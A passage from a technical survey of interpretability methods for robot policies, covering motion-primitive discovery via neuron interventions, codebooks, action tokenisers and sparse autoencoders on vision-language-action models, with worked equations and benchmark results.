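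The interventions test more directly whether the activity produces the movement. Merel and colleagues picked the units whose activity changed most during a spinning jump and held them at their average values. With 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer frozen, the rat could no longer perform the jump. When they froze core units instead, it still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. They also overwrote a layer's state with the average activity from a natural spin, which sometimes made the rat spin in the middle of the two-touch task. This worked more reliably in layers near the output, and success depended on the rat's posture at the time. The freezing experiment shows that the last policy layer matters for the jump, but it doesn't isolate a component for jumping, because freezing half a layer is a large intervention and the chosen units were not compared with random ones.

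The successor study, *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024), trained networks to copy the recorded movements of real rats. An encoder compressed the next 20 to 200 milliseconds of the desired movement, and a decoder combined the result with the body's current state to compute joint torques. The networks trained on 847 five-second clips and also reproduced movements outside that set. Their activity predicted the firing of neurons in the rats' striatum and motor cortex better than any measured feature of the movement did. The *Author Correction* (2025) fixed a bug that had excluded many cells. The fix raised the counts from 1,249 to 2,654 neurons in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and left the conclusions unchanged.

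The network that better matched the brain continuously converts a desired movement into torques. Its design does not require a library of discrete units, and the behaviour categories in the analysis again came from clustering the movement.

### Logic rules for single neurons

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied individual neurons in very small policies. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the state of the world. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "the pole hangs to the lower right and swings clockwise", which they read as a strategy that the neuron represents. A second model then inferred the path from the neuron's activity alone, so the rules could still be used when the robot's exact state could not be measured.

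To score a network, they asked whether each rule belonged to one neuron. Leaving out a correction for overlapping rules, their mutual information gap for a rule $r$ is

$$\frac{I(z^{(1)}; r) - I(z^{(2)}; r)}{H(r)} ,$$

where $H(r)$ is the uncertainty about whether the rule applies, $I$ is the part of it that a neuron's activity removes, and $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are the most and second most informative neurons. In a lane-following task, the average was 0.39 for a sparse, worm-inspired network called a neural circuit policy and at most 0.20 for five other architectures. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the same design also led, but only by 0.22 to 0.19. One of its neurons there followed the phases of the gait. Another peaked when the runner touched down too early and risked a fall.

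The rules are easy to name because people chose their state variables, but this also limits the tree to what those variables can express. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that each rule describes a single time step. A rule can therefore identify the moment of an early touchdown, but not a movement with a beginning and an end. The trees also show when a neuron is active, but not whether the policy depends on it.

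### Switches inside a frozen network

These earlier studies examined policies with a few dozen or a few hundred units. A VLA has far more, and superposition makes any single unit a poor basis for a rule. Much of the recent work therefore uses sparse autoencoders, which learn directions in activation space instead of relying on single neurons. Researchers have also returned to switching models, now using them to steer the network as well as describe it.

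Kobayashi and colleagues trained sequence models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a given order. One environment was a grid world, the other a simulated four-legged robot that the model had to control joint by joint. The models received no labels for the current destination. After training, Kobayashi and colleagues froze each model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which edits the residual stream $e_t$ near the middle layer:

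$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t .$$

The matrix $U_t$ depends on a code $z_t$, and a learned switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code survives:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1} .$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is a newly proposed code. Training rewards accurate prediction of the actions and penalises the information in each proposal. An informative new code helps only when it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so a good solution keeps the same code while the agent pursues one destination.

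The metacontroller learned to keep its switch near 0 and raise it abruptly to about 1 when the destination changed, without labels marking the changes. The codes also kept their meaning, such as "go to blue", in new layouts and with new timings. In another test, the robot had to visit longer sequences of locations in orders absent from training. Sampling ordinary actions from the pretrained model completed such a task about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning on the codes reached a high success rate.

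Of the methods for finding units after training, this one comes closest to passing all four tests from the first section. The units recur, switch at identifiable events, cause the behaviour and combine in new orders. But Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks out of separate destinations, so the boundaries were clean. Picking up a can and lowering it into a basket may not divide so neatly, and they caution that their setting is controlled. During discovery the metacontroller also uses the whole episode, including the future. To run it live, they had to replace that part with a policy that uses only the past. The codes are also continuous vectors, and only the timing of the switches between them is close to discrete.

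### From a continuous motor space to a list of codes

A designer who wants primitives can also build them into the policy. In *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018) compressed thousands of expert policies for a simulated humanoid into one network with a narrow continuous layer in the middle. The network could imitate an unfamiliar movement after a single example, and new controllers could perform other tasks by sending commands to the middle layer. A primitive in this sense is a point in a continuous space, so the primitives can't be counted and have no clear boundaries between them.

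Vector quantisation turns the space into a list. An encoder maps an action chunk $A$ to a vector $z$, and the network replaces $z$ with the nearest entry $e_k$ of a learned codebook. A decoder then has to reconstruct the chunk from $e_k$. The standard loss has three terms:

$$L = \lVert A - \mathrm{Dec}(e_k) \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}(z) - e_k \rVert^2 + c\, \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}(e_k) \rVert^2 .$$

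The symbol sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The second term therefore moves the code towards the encoder's output, and the third, with weight $c$, moves the output towards the code. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if the replacement had not happened.

With three codes, $e_1 = (0, 0)$, $e_2 = (1, 0)$ and $e_3 = (0, 2)$, and an encoder output $z = (0.8, 0.5)$, the squared distances are 0.89, 0.29 and 2.89, so the network uses $e_2$. If the reconstruction error is 0.10 and $c = 0.25$, the loss is 0.10 + 0.29 + 0.0725, or about 0.46. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves $e_2$ to (0.96, 0.10). A second chunk with $z = (0.9, -0.3)$ is also assigned code 2. The decoder then can't distinguish the two chunks, so if code 2 stands for "carry", the difference between these two carries is lost.

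Code 3 received no chunk in this example, so it did not move. When this happens to most of the codebook, researchers speak of codebook collapse. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it with the normalised perplexity

$$\frac{1}{K} \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of chunks that receive code $k$. If codes 1 and 2 each receive half of the chunks and code 3 none, the value is 2/3. With total collapse it is 1/3, and with even use 1. The same paper prefers finite scalar quantisation, which rounds each coordinate of $z$ to one of a few fixed levels and so has no codebook to learn. It consistently used its codes more evenly than vector quantisation did. Another remedy, which *MuGen* (2026) applies in a humanoid controller, replaces the second loss term with a running average of the encoder outputs that each code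 receives.

Even use says little about meaning. A quantiser that cut every carry at arbitrary points could use all its codes equally often.

### Whether the codes match nameable movements

LISA, a 2022 method, uses the instruction and recent observations to pick a code, which then guides the policy for a fixed number of steps. To name the codes, the paper checks which instruction words occur most often with each one. This check is sensible but ambiguous, because a code that often occurs with "drawer" may stand for pulling, the drawer's position on the table, or the whole task.

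Three methods from 2024 learn their codes from the actions. VQ-BeT encodes short chunks of actions, QueST describes a longer chunk with a sequence of codes, and PRISE merges frequent sequences of codes into longer tokens, so its units can differ in duration. *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (Li, Blank and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually validate such codebooks by how well they reconstruct demonstrations. This doesn't test whether a code corresponds to a movement that people could name. A better check would be to show people several clips with the same code, from scenes outside the training data, and ask whether the movement is the same, with randomly grouped clips as a control.

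Success rates don't settle the matter either. When Li and colleagues ran these policies on LIBERO-90, the 90 mixed LIBERO tasks outside LIBERO-Long, QueST succeeded in 85.0% of rollouts and VQ-BeT in 69.6%. Of two policies without codebooks, ACT (a small transformer that predicts action chunks) succeeded in 78.8% and Diffusion Policy in 91.7%. A policy with a codebook can evidently perform well, but a high score could come from the decoder as much as from the codes. In MuGen, for instance, the decoder receives the body's state along with the code, so the code alone doesn't determine the movement. The same code can produce different joint commands in different states, which helps if "carry" is to work for both a can and a bowl.

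A code for a fixed number of steps can begin halfway through a grasp and end halfway through a lift. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) uses variable durations instead. It quantises states first, and each action code represents the transition from one quantised state to the next, lasting until the quantised state changes. The codes line up with events such as a grasp only if the quantised state changes when those events start and end.

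### Why compressed action tokens need not be primitives

Some policies output tokens that look like a vocabulary of movements but serve a different purpose. FAST, the tokeniser behind π0-FAST, compresses action chunks so that a language model can predict them efficiently. It applies the discrete cosine transform, rounds the coefficients, and merges frequent runs of them into single tokens.

A person would describe a chunk with the sideways movements 1, 1, −1, −1 as two steps right and two steps left. The transform rewrites it as a sum of four waves with strengths 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77, which round to 0, 2, 0 and −1. No number stands for "right" or "left", because each wave runs through the whole chunk. Deleting the −1 changes all four movements, to about 1.31, 0.54, −0.54 and −1.31. Merging frequent runs of numbers in the compressed list does not restore the division into right and left steps,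 because a frequent run need not correspond to one stretch of time.

Some tokens may still correlate with recognisable movements. For example, one token might usually appear when the arm moves fast. But the method selects tokens that keep descriptions short, so any such correlation is a by-product that researchers would have to demonstrate. The same caution applies to more recent tokenisers such as FASTer and ordered action tokens, both cited in *CAP* (2026), a paper on tokenised policies.

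### The cost of a movement vocabulary

In most codebook policies, the codes, the network that chooses among them and the decoder are trained together. If the robot drops a can, you can't tell from the success rate which of the three failed. Li and colleagues separated them by applying the codebook to a finished policy instead of building it into one.

They cut demonstrations into overlapping segments of 20 steps, about one second each, and rotated them so that the same motion in different horizontal directions would match. Then they clustered the segments into 256 groups and replaced each cluster's centre with the nearest real segment. While the robot runs, their method finds the stored segment $P$ closest to the chunk $C$ that the policy predicts. It rotates $P$ into place and executes

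$$P + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = (C - P)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{b\,r}{\lVert C - P \rVert}\Big).$$

The radius $r$ reflects how much the demonstrations in that cluster varied, and $b$ sets how much of that radius the correction may use. The robot plays back the stored segment, apart from its rotation, when $b = 0$ and follows the original policy when $b$ is very large.

Across 13 combinations of policy and benchmark, the vocabulary with $b = 0.5$ changed the success rate by +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 1.9. On a real arm, a fine-tuned π0.5 stacked a cylinder on the correct cube in 15 of 15 attempts without the vocabulary and 13 of 15 with it. These are too few attempts to detect anything but a large difference.

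Performance depends a good deal on the correction. In one run, ACT reached 79.9% by itself, 79.4% through the vocabulary with $b = 0.5$, and 58.8% through the vocabulary with no correction. At $b = 0.5$, the executed movement typically differed from the stored segment by 7 centimetres, out of 39 centimetres of commanded travel, which is more than the five-centimetre basket shift that put the soup on the floor. The stored segments therefore capture the general form of a movement, but much of its aim comes from the continuous correction.

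Li and colleagues next trained discrete policies that choose a segment, its rotation and its correction. For the version based on ACT, the original policy succeeded in 78.8% of rollouts, and in 80.2% when they ran its actions through the vocabulary. Success was about 79% when the new policy chose the segment and the old policy supplied the rotation and correction, but it fell to 67.1% when the new policy supplied all three. The new policy therefore chose segments well but had trouble placing them accurately. The choice of segment still matters, since forcing ACT to use the fifth-nearest segment lowered success by 19 points, and using a random one lowered it by 69. A discrete policy that generated its corrections by flow matching did no worse when it supplied all three parts, so the loss is not inherent to discrete vocabularies.

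Some of the 256 segments are easy to name. Li and colleagues show a reach, a transport with the gripper closed, a change in the gripper's state and a near-idle motion. They picked these examples for illustration, not through a test with independent raters. Because the segments have a fixed length and overlap, a transport segment can begin at any point in a carry.

With 128 or more segments, ACT did as well using the vocabulary as without it, although larger vocabularies continued to reconstruct the demonstrations more accurately. Choosing the size by reconstruction accuracy would therefore give several times more segments than the tasks need. Matching movements regardless of horizontal direction helped more when the vocabulary was small, adding about 3 points with 256 segments and 10 with 64. When Li and colleagues removed the most used segment, or five heavily used ones, any change in success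 was within the noise because neighbouring segments replaced them. The number 256 should therefore not be read as a count of the primitives in the tasks.

How well a vocabulary worked on new tasks depended on how different the tasks were. ACT did about as well with the LIBERO-90 vocabulary on LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long) as it did without any vocabulary. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, the same vocabulary lowered the scores of three policies by 4 to 8 points, while one built from RoboCasa's own demonstrations caused no measurable drop. Those demonstrations effectively occupied only 100 of the 256 LIBERO-90 segments. Clustering both datasets together largely closed the gap without retraining the policy. Each policy had been trained on the benchmark it was tested on, so these tests measure whether the list of movements transfers, not whether a policy can choose among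 them in an unfamiliar scene.

### Built-in codes and units found afterwards

Changing a built-in code can change the movement directly because the policy must act through it, which isn't guaranteed for a cluster of hidden states. But the codes a policy uses don't always match the units a researcher hoped for. Kobayashi and colleagues got better units when they first trained the base model to predict actions, then froze it and trained the metacontroller. When they trained the two together, the switch usually fired once at the start and never again. The combined network still minimised its loss, but it no longer divided the task at the destinations.

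Consistent with this, Li and colleagues conclude that adding an editable list of movements to a trained continuous policy works at least as well as learning a discrete policy. They edited the list by deleting the 64 segments that exceeded a speed limit, which cut the share of chunks in which ACT broke the limit from 28.4% to 11.9% with no loss of success.

Their result also illustrates the difference between a pattern in behaviour and a unit in the network. ACT and Diffusion Policy have no codebook, yet both succeed just as often when their actions are limited to a list of 256 movements.

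Codebooks and clusters also assume that each moment belongs to a single unit. But a robot may be carrying a bowl, tilting it and slowing down at the same time. A codebook can represent this fully only if each combination has its own code, so ten movements at three speeds and two tilts would need 60 codes. Otherwise it has to discard some of the information or rely on the decoder to supply it. A sparse autoencoder instead represents the same moment as a sum of several features.

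## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions in activation space and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature is a direction together with its strength at each moment. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels.

### Superposition

A space with 4,096 coordinates can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that overlap slightly. A network can therefore represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

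An activation with two coordinates can represent three features: closing the gripper along (1, 0), raising the arm along (0, 1) and tilting the hand along (0.6, 0.8). Closing and tilting both change the first coordinate, so that coordinate has no single meaning. Closing at strength 5 gives the activation (5, 0). A later layer that measures tilting along (0.6, 0.8) then gets 3 instead of 0, but this error is harmless if real tilts usually give larger values.

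The ambiguity gets worse when two features are active together. Closing at strength 3 and raising at strength 4 together give the vector (3, 4), and so does tilting alone at strength 5. A sparse autoencoder favours the explanation with fewer features, so it recovers the policy's own features only if the policy uses few of them at a time. Researchers borrowed this assumption from work on language models, and nobody has shown that it holds for movement.

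### Encoding, selecting and decoding

Grant and colleagues use a common design called a TopK autoencoder. Let $h$ be the activation, $b$ a learned offset, and $W$ a matrix with one row per feature. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b .$$

The encoder measures how far $h - b$ extends along each feature's direction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its remaining value and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$.

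With the three directions above, $b = 0$ and $k = 1$, the activation (3, 4) gives the values 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The activation (3, 3) gives 3, 3 and 4.2. TopK keeps the 4.2, and the decoder returns 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36). The squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36, or 2% of the activation's squared length of 18.

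A larger $k$ doesn't necessarily improve the reconstruction. With $k = 2$, the same autoencoder would also keep one of the features tied at 3. If it kept the first, it would return (5.52, 3.36), because the overlapping directions count part of the activation twice. Training has to find directions that reconstruct activations well in the combinations that TopK selects.

The loss is the squared error plus a term for dead features. A feature that is never among the $k$ largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so the squared error gives training no information about how to improve it. Without a remedy it stays unused. Grant and colleagues therefore minimise

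$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\, \big\lVert r - W^\top \mathrm{TopK}_{512}(z_{\text{dead}}) \big\rVert^2, \qquad r = h - \hat h .$$

The second term trains the 512 dead features with the largest encoder values to rebuild $r$, the part the active features missed. In the example, $r$ = (0.48, −0.36). A dead fourth feature along (0.8, −0.6) would have an encoder value of 0.6 and rebuild $r$ exactly. Training would turn a dead feature that pointed elsewhere towards $r$.

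*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) selects the largest values across a whole training batch, so $k$ is only an average and a complicated moment can use more features than a simple one. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) first scales every activation to the same length, and counts a feature as dead if it has not been active for 500 training steps. Both papers use separate learned matrices for encoding and decoding. All three designs assume that a feature is a single direction. Featurizers with several dimensions per unit relax this assumption.

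### Running the policy on its reconstructions

Even a 2% error can change what the robot does, depending on how the later layers use the activation. Suppose a later layer moves the arm left or right according to the second coordinate minus the first. The difference is 0 for the original activation (3, 3), so the arm stays where it is, but 0.84 for the reconstruction (2.52, 3.36), so the arm moves.

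A direct way to test an autoencoder is to replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction at every step and measure the robot's success rate. Jin and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and π0.5 on all four LIBERO suites, with ten rollouts per task and a separate autoencoder for each suite and layer. Without any replacement, OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of rollouts and π0.5 in about 96 to 97%.

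| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Features in use | Success on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 8.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.963 to 0.996 | over 99% | 95.8% to 97.8% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 0 | 0.997 | 40.6% | 96.5% |
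| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 0.997 | 14.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 11 | 0.984 | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 0.959 | 96.7% | 97.2% |

Reconstruction quality hardly corresponds to task success. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never completed a task. In the last layer of π0.5's expert, it explained 95.9%, and the policy worked as well as before. If a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, they dominate the variance, so an autoencoder can explain 99.9% of it and still reconstruct the smaller ones poorly, even though the policy may depend on them.

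A sparse autoencoder can also lose information without changing the robot's movement. Jin and colleagues trained probes to predict from OpenVLA's activations whether a rollout would succeed. On LIBERO-Spatial, a probe on the original activations had a balanced accuracy of 0.976, compared with 0.794 for a probe on the autoencoder's features. The gap was smaller on the other suites, and only 0.016 on LIBERO-Object.

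### Why OpenVLA fails

Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to its action bins. A small disturbance in an early layer can change which bin the policy selects for one action token, and the error then spreads to later tokens. Most failed rollouts ended with the arm almost motionless. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept selecting nearly the same tiny movement. Layer 31 is the last layer, so an error there has the least opportunity to grow.

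The policy picks the highest-scoring token, so a disturbed activation could make it pick the token for a distant bin, such as one for standing still. Rounding to a neighbouring bin can't be the whole explanation, since neighbouring bins differ by less than 1% of the range.

Grant and colleagues independently found the same pattern. Their autoencoders explained 87 to 96% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations, but the policy's success rate with reconstructed activations was zero at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions, averaged 80% success with reconstructions across the 32 layers, compared with 95% without them. This comparison supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of OpenVLA's action bins, because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight actions in a single pass instead of one token after another. OpenVLA's autoencoders may also have been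 weaker. Only about 1,000 of the 32,768 features at layer 16 were ever active, and the layer 0 autoencoder explained the least variance even though nearly all its features were active.

Success also depends on which activations are replaced with their reconstructions. On LIBERO-Spatial, Jin and colleagues measured 67% success when they reconstructed the whole residual stream at layer 31, and 83% when they reconstructed only what that layer's feed-forward part adds to the stream, which leaves everything from the earlier layers unchanged.

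### One code per token or one per moment

π0.5's expert computes an activation for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. A per-token autoencoder reconstructs each of them separately. An averaged one receives their mean, and its reconstruction is copied to all 50 positions. Averaging reduces storage and gives one list of features per moment, which is convenient for comparing features with the video.

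Grant and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on five policies and ran each policy on the reconstructions. The policies were π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, X-VLA (about 1 billion parameters, for several types of robot) and GR00T N1.5 (3 billion parameters, designed for humanoids). The figures below are averages over layers and LIBERO suites. The "temporal" column shows results for a third kind of autoencoder, trained with a loss that makes consecutive codes similar.

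| Policy | Unmodified | Per-token | Averaged | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action layers) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

The collapse of π0.5 makes sense, because the 50 positions represent successive future actions and averaging gives the expert the same vector at every position. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, 1,748 of 2,500 rollouts succeeded with the per-token autoencoders and 9 with the averaged ones. The averaged autoencoders had a normalised error of at most 0.05, but this was presumably measured against the mean they were trained on, so it would not include the information lost by averaging.

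Grant and colleagues varied $k$ at two layers of the expert, and the per-token version did better in all 16 comparisons. They also found the same ranking with three random seeds and with a quarter of the training data.

The evidence that SmolVLA doesn't need separate activations for each action is weaker. Its code bypasses the place where Grant and colleagues normally intervene, so they replaced only the feed-forward output and left the rest of the residual stream intact. The OpenVLA comparison shows that this disrupts a model less, so SmolVLA might also need separate activations if someone replaced the whole stream.

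A similar doubt applies to the backbone of π0.5. On LIBERO-Object, the policy never succeeded with averaged reconstructions at backbone layers 0 to 12, but succeeded 60 to 85% of the time with them at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues infer that the late layers encode the scene and goal in a way that hardly varies by position. Jin and colleagues point out that an edit after a backbone layer reaches the expert only through later backbone layers, so an edit after layer 17 cannot reach it. The late layers may tolerate averaging because the expert uses little of their output.

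Tolerance also depends on the type of information. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added back the difference that the real instruction makes to X-VLA's language activations. This restored the right task in 50 of 90 rollouts. It did so in 54 of 90 after a per-token autoencoder had reconstructed the activations, but in only 2 of 90 with an averaged autoencoder and an averaged difference. Averaging may preserve enough information in X-VLA's movement layers, but not in its representation of the instruction.

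### How the reconstruction is written back

An averaged reconstruction does not have to overwrite the individual tokens. Write $h_i$ for the activation at position $i$, $\bar h$ for the average and $\hat{\bar h}$ for its reconstruction. The two options are

$$h_i' = \hat{\bar h} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_i' = h_i + (\hat{\bar h} - \bar h).$$

Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 5, and the autoencoder reconstructs their average of 3 as 2.9. Replacement sets both tokens to 2.9. The second option, a residual write-back, shifts them to 0.9 and 4.9, which preserves the difference between them. Grant and colleagues describe their residual method only briefly, but they say it would change nothing for per-token autoencoders, which fits this formula.

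In single matched tests, which did not include π0.5, the residual method raised success with averaged autoencoders from 0 to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82% on GR00T and from 3.3 to 100% on X-VLA. Success therefore collapses mostly because averaging erases the differences between tokens, and much less because the autoencoder reconstructs the average poorly.

These numbers seem inconsistent with the table above. Grant and colleagues state that all the averaged results in the table used replacement, yet X-VLA and GR00T score 80.4% and 82.6% there, against 3.3% and 2% under replacement in the single-layer tests. One layer can do much worse than the average of all layers, but this gap is very large. They also write that these two policies tolerate averaging only with the residual method. Until someone resolves this, I would treat the claim that X-VLA works better with averaged activations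 as unconfirmed. The results for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT don't have this problem.

Researchers who want to edit single features use a different residual formula. If $z$ is the original code and $z'$ the edited one, both Grant and colleagues and Jin and colleagues compute

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z),$$

where Dec is the decoder. With no feature changed, the policy runs exactly as before, however bad the reconstruction is. An autoencoder that fails the replacement test can therefore still be used for editing, and Jin and colleagues do edit OpenVLA at layer 31. But the failure means that its features leave out something the policy needs, and nobody can find that part by inspecting them.

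### A loss that makes consecutive codes similar

Someone looking for motion primitives would like features that stay on throughout a grasp or a carry instead of flickering from frame to frame. The temporal-contrastive loss, which Grant and colleagues took from work on language models, encourages this. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between example $i$'s code at one moment and example $j$'s code at the moment before. For a batch of $N$ examples, the added term is

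$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{c_{ij}} - c_{ii}\Big),$$

together with its mirror image in time. It rewards a code for being closer to its own predecessor than to the predecessors of other examples in the batch.

Success was lower than with ordinary per-token autoencoders on all five policies, by 4 points on GR00T and by 34 on OpenVLA-OFT. In a diagnostic at one layer, the similarity between consecutive codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997. Grant and colleagues explain that neighbouring moments already shared most of their active features, so training could lower the loss by making the strengths of those features nearly equal too. The codes then no longer showed how far a movement had progressed. Variance explained, the usual measure, did not reveal this problem, as it stayed at 0.97 or more on π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T.

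The experiment tests only one setting, in which the new term and the reconstruction error have equal weight. A smaller weight might give smoother features without this damage. OpenVLA-OFT's large drop may have another cause, since that model had much less training data than the others and its codes became less similar.

### Dictionary size and dead features

Recent work on π0.5 uses between one and eight features per activation coordinate. Swann and colleagues use one, because larger dictionaries left far more features dead and weren't noticeably easier to interpret. But the reason for using an autoencoder is that the policy may represent more features than it has coordinates. If it does, a dictionary with one feature per coordinate has to merge some or leave them out.

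A larger dictionary doesn't guarantee better reconstructions. With 1,024 features for the expert, Jin and colleagues kept success above 95% at all four layers they tested. Grant and colleagues used 8,192 features and the same $k$ of 64, and averaged 81% success over all 18 layers. The training recipes differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to dictionary size. For example, Jin and colleagues trained on 400 million vectors, counting repeats, while Grant and colleagues' standard recipe used about 50 million.

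Dead features, which never activate, make the code less sparse than its total number of features suggests. At layer 5 of π0.5's expert, only about 150 (14.8%) of Jin and colleagues' 1,024 features were ever active. Since 64 are active at a time, the average live feature is active for more than 40% of the vectors. A feature active that often is unlikely to represent a specific event such as closing the gripper, even though this autoencoder preserved the robot's success almost perfectly.

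Choosing $k$ involves a similar compromise. When Grant and colleagues tested two layers of the expert, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 increased success on per-token reconstructions from 45% to 85%, about the level of the unmodified policy. But a researcher then has 128 features to interpret for every token.

### Stability across training seeds

Training an autoencoder from different random starting values can produce different features. Swann and colleagues trained seven autoencoders on layer 5 of π0.5's backbone and found that their strongest features followed similar patterns over time. They illustrate this with the top five features in one episode, so it is a visual check on a small sample.

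Jin and colleagues tested stability by training autoencoders with three random seeds at each of two sites, layer 31 of OpenVLA and layer 17 of π0.5's expert. The variance explained, the share of live features and the policy's success rate when run on reconstructed activations hardly changed between seeds. They then ranked features by how strongly their activity changes at key moments of a movement, and matched features from different autoencoders by direction. The overall rankings agreed well, with median correlations of about 0.9, but any two seeds shared only zero to two of their top five features.

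One autoencoder may use a single feature to represent what another splits across several correlated features. A claim that a particular feature is the policy's unit for grasping should therefore be tested on autoencoders trained with different random seeds. Similar reconstruction scores across seeds don't show that the features match, because the scores were nearly identical even where the top features differed.

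### Size and range of the training data

Swann and colleagues note that robotics has orders of magnitude less data for training sparse autoencoders than language model research does. Their activations come from about 840,000 time steps in the LIBERO demonstrations and 2,000 DROID episodes. Grant and colleagues' standard recipe uses 500,000 vectors, but the effective amount of data is smaller because the vectors come from only about 10,000 passes through the policy, with 50 closely related tokens in each.

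More training data of the same kind may not be the most urgent need for sparse autoencoders. Grant and colleagues trained them on 25%, 50% and 100% of their LIBERO-Goal data. With per-token reconstructions, the policy's success rate was between 78% and 92% at all three sizes, compared with 96% for the unmodified policy.

The range of scenes seems to matter more. An autoencoder trained on X-VLA's first layer in LIBERO explained 99% of the variance there, but only 34% when the policy controlled a WidowX, a different arm in another simulator. In the middle layers, autoencoders trained on LIBERO did no better on the WidowX than predicting the mean. The policy may still use some of the same features in both settings, but these autoencoders can't show whether it does. Testing whether a "carry" feature recurs in a new environment requires either an autoencoder trained on data that includes that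 environment or a reliable way to match features between two autoencoders.

### Usable directions from averaged activations

Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in π0.5's backbone, including at layer 5, where most of their examples come from. In Grant and colleagues' test, replacing the activations at this layer with averaged reconstructions reduced success to zero. Yet when Swann and colleagues steered the policy along two of the directions they had found there, the robot's behaviour changed as they had predicted.

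The two results are compatible because Swann and colleagues never write a reconstruction back. They take a feature's direction $v$ from the decoder and add the same multiple of it to every token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar h' = \bar h + \alpha v .$$

The edit shifts the average along the direction that the autoencoder learned and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 turns the values 1 and 5 into 1.5 and 5.5. An averaged autoencoder can't provide the bowl's location in the image, but it doesn't need to for this kind of edit, because the original activations still contain that information.

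They averaged partly to save storage. The three camera inputs produce 768 image tokens per time step, and storing them all for one layer of their DROID sample would take about 3.5 terabytes. In a smaller trial, they kept the text tokens separate and averaged only within each camera image. The resulting features looked promising but were generally harder to interpret than those from full averaging.

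Averaging over tokens limits which features the autoencoder can find. If a feature has a strength of 10 in 8 of 800 tokens and zero in the rest, its strength in the average is 0.1, and the autoencoder may miss it. The method therefore captures information spread across many tokens, such as the phase of the movement, more readily than details of a small object. The edit is also less specific than the feature, because it pushes every token in the same direction, including those where the feature was never active.

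## Telling recurring movement features from memorised episodes

A sparse autoencoder trained on one backbone layer of π0.5 produces about 2,000 unlabelled features. Some are active whenever the robot is about to grasp any object, while others are active throughout one training episode and almost nowhere else. Both kinds help to reconstruct the activations, so researchers can't use the autoencoder's loss to tell them apart, and checking every feature against video would take too long.

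Swann and colleagues sort features by the pattern of their activity over time. Jin and colleagues start from the gripper's path and look for features that change at its turning points.

### Four measurements of a feature's activity

Let $s_t$ be 1 if a feature's strength in frame $t$ exceeds a small threshold and 0 otherwise, with $s_0 = 0$. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reuse the four metrics of Swann and colleagues and write two of them, for an episode of $T$ frames, as

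$$o = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\; s_t - s_{t-1}), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{\sum_t s_t}{o} .$$

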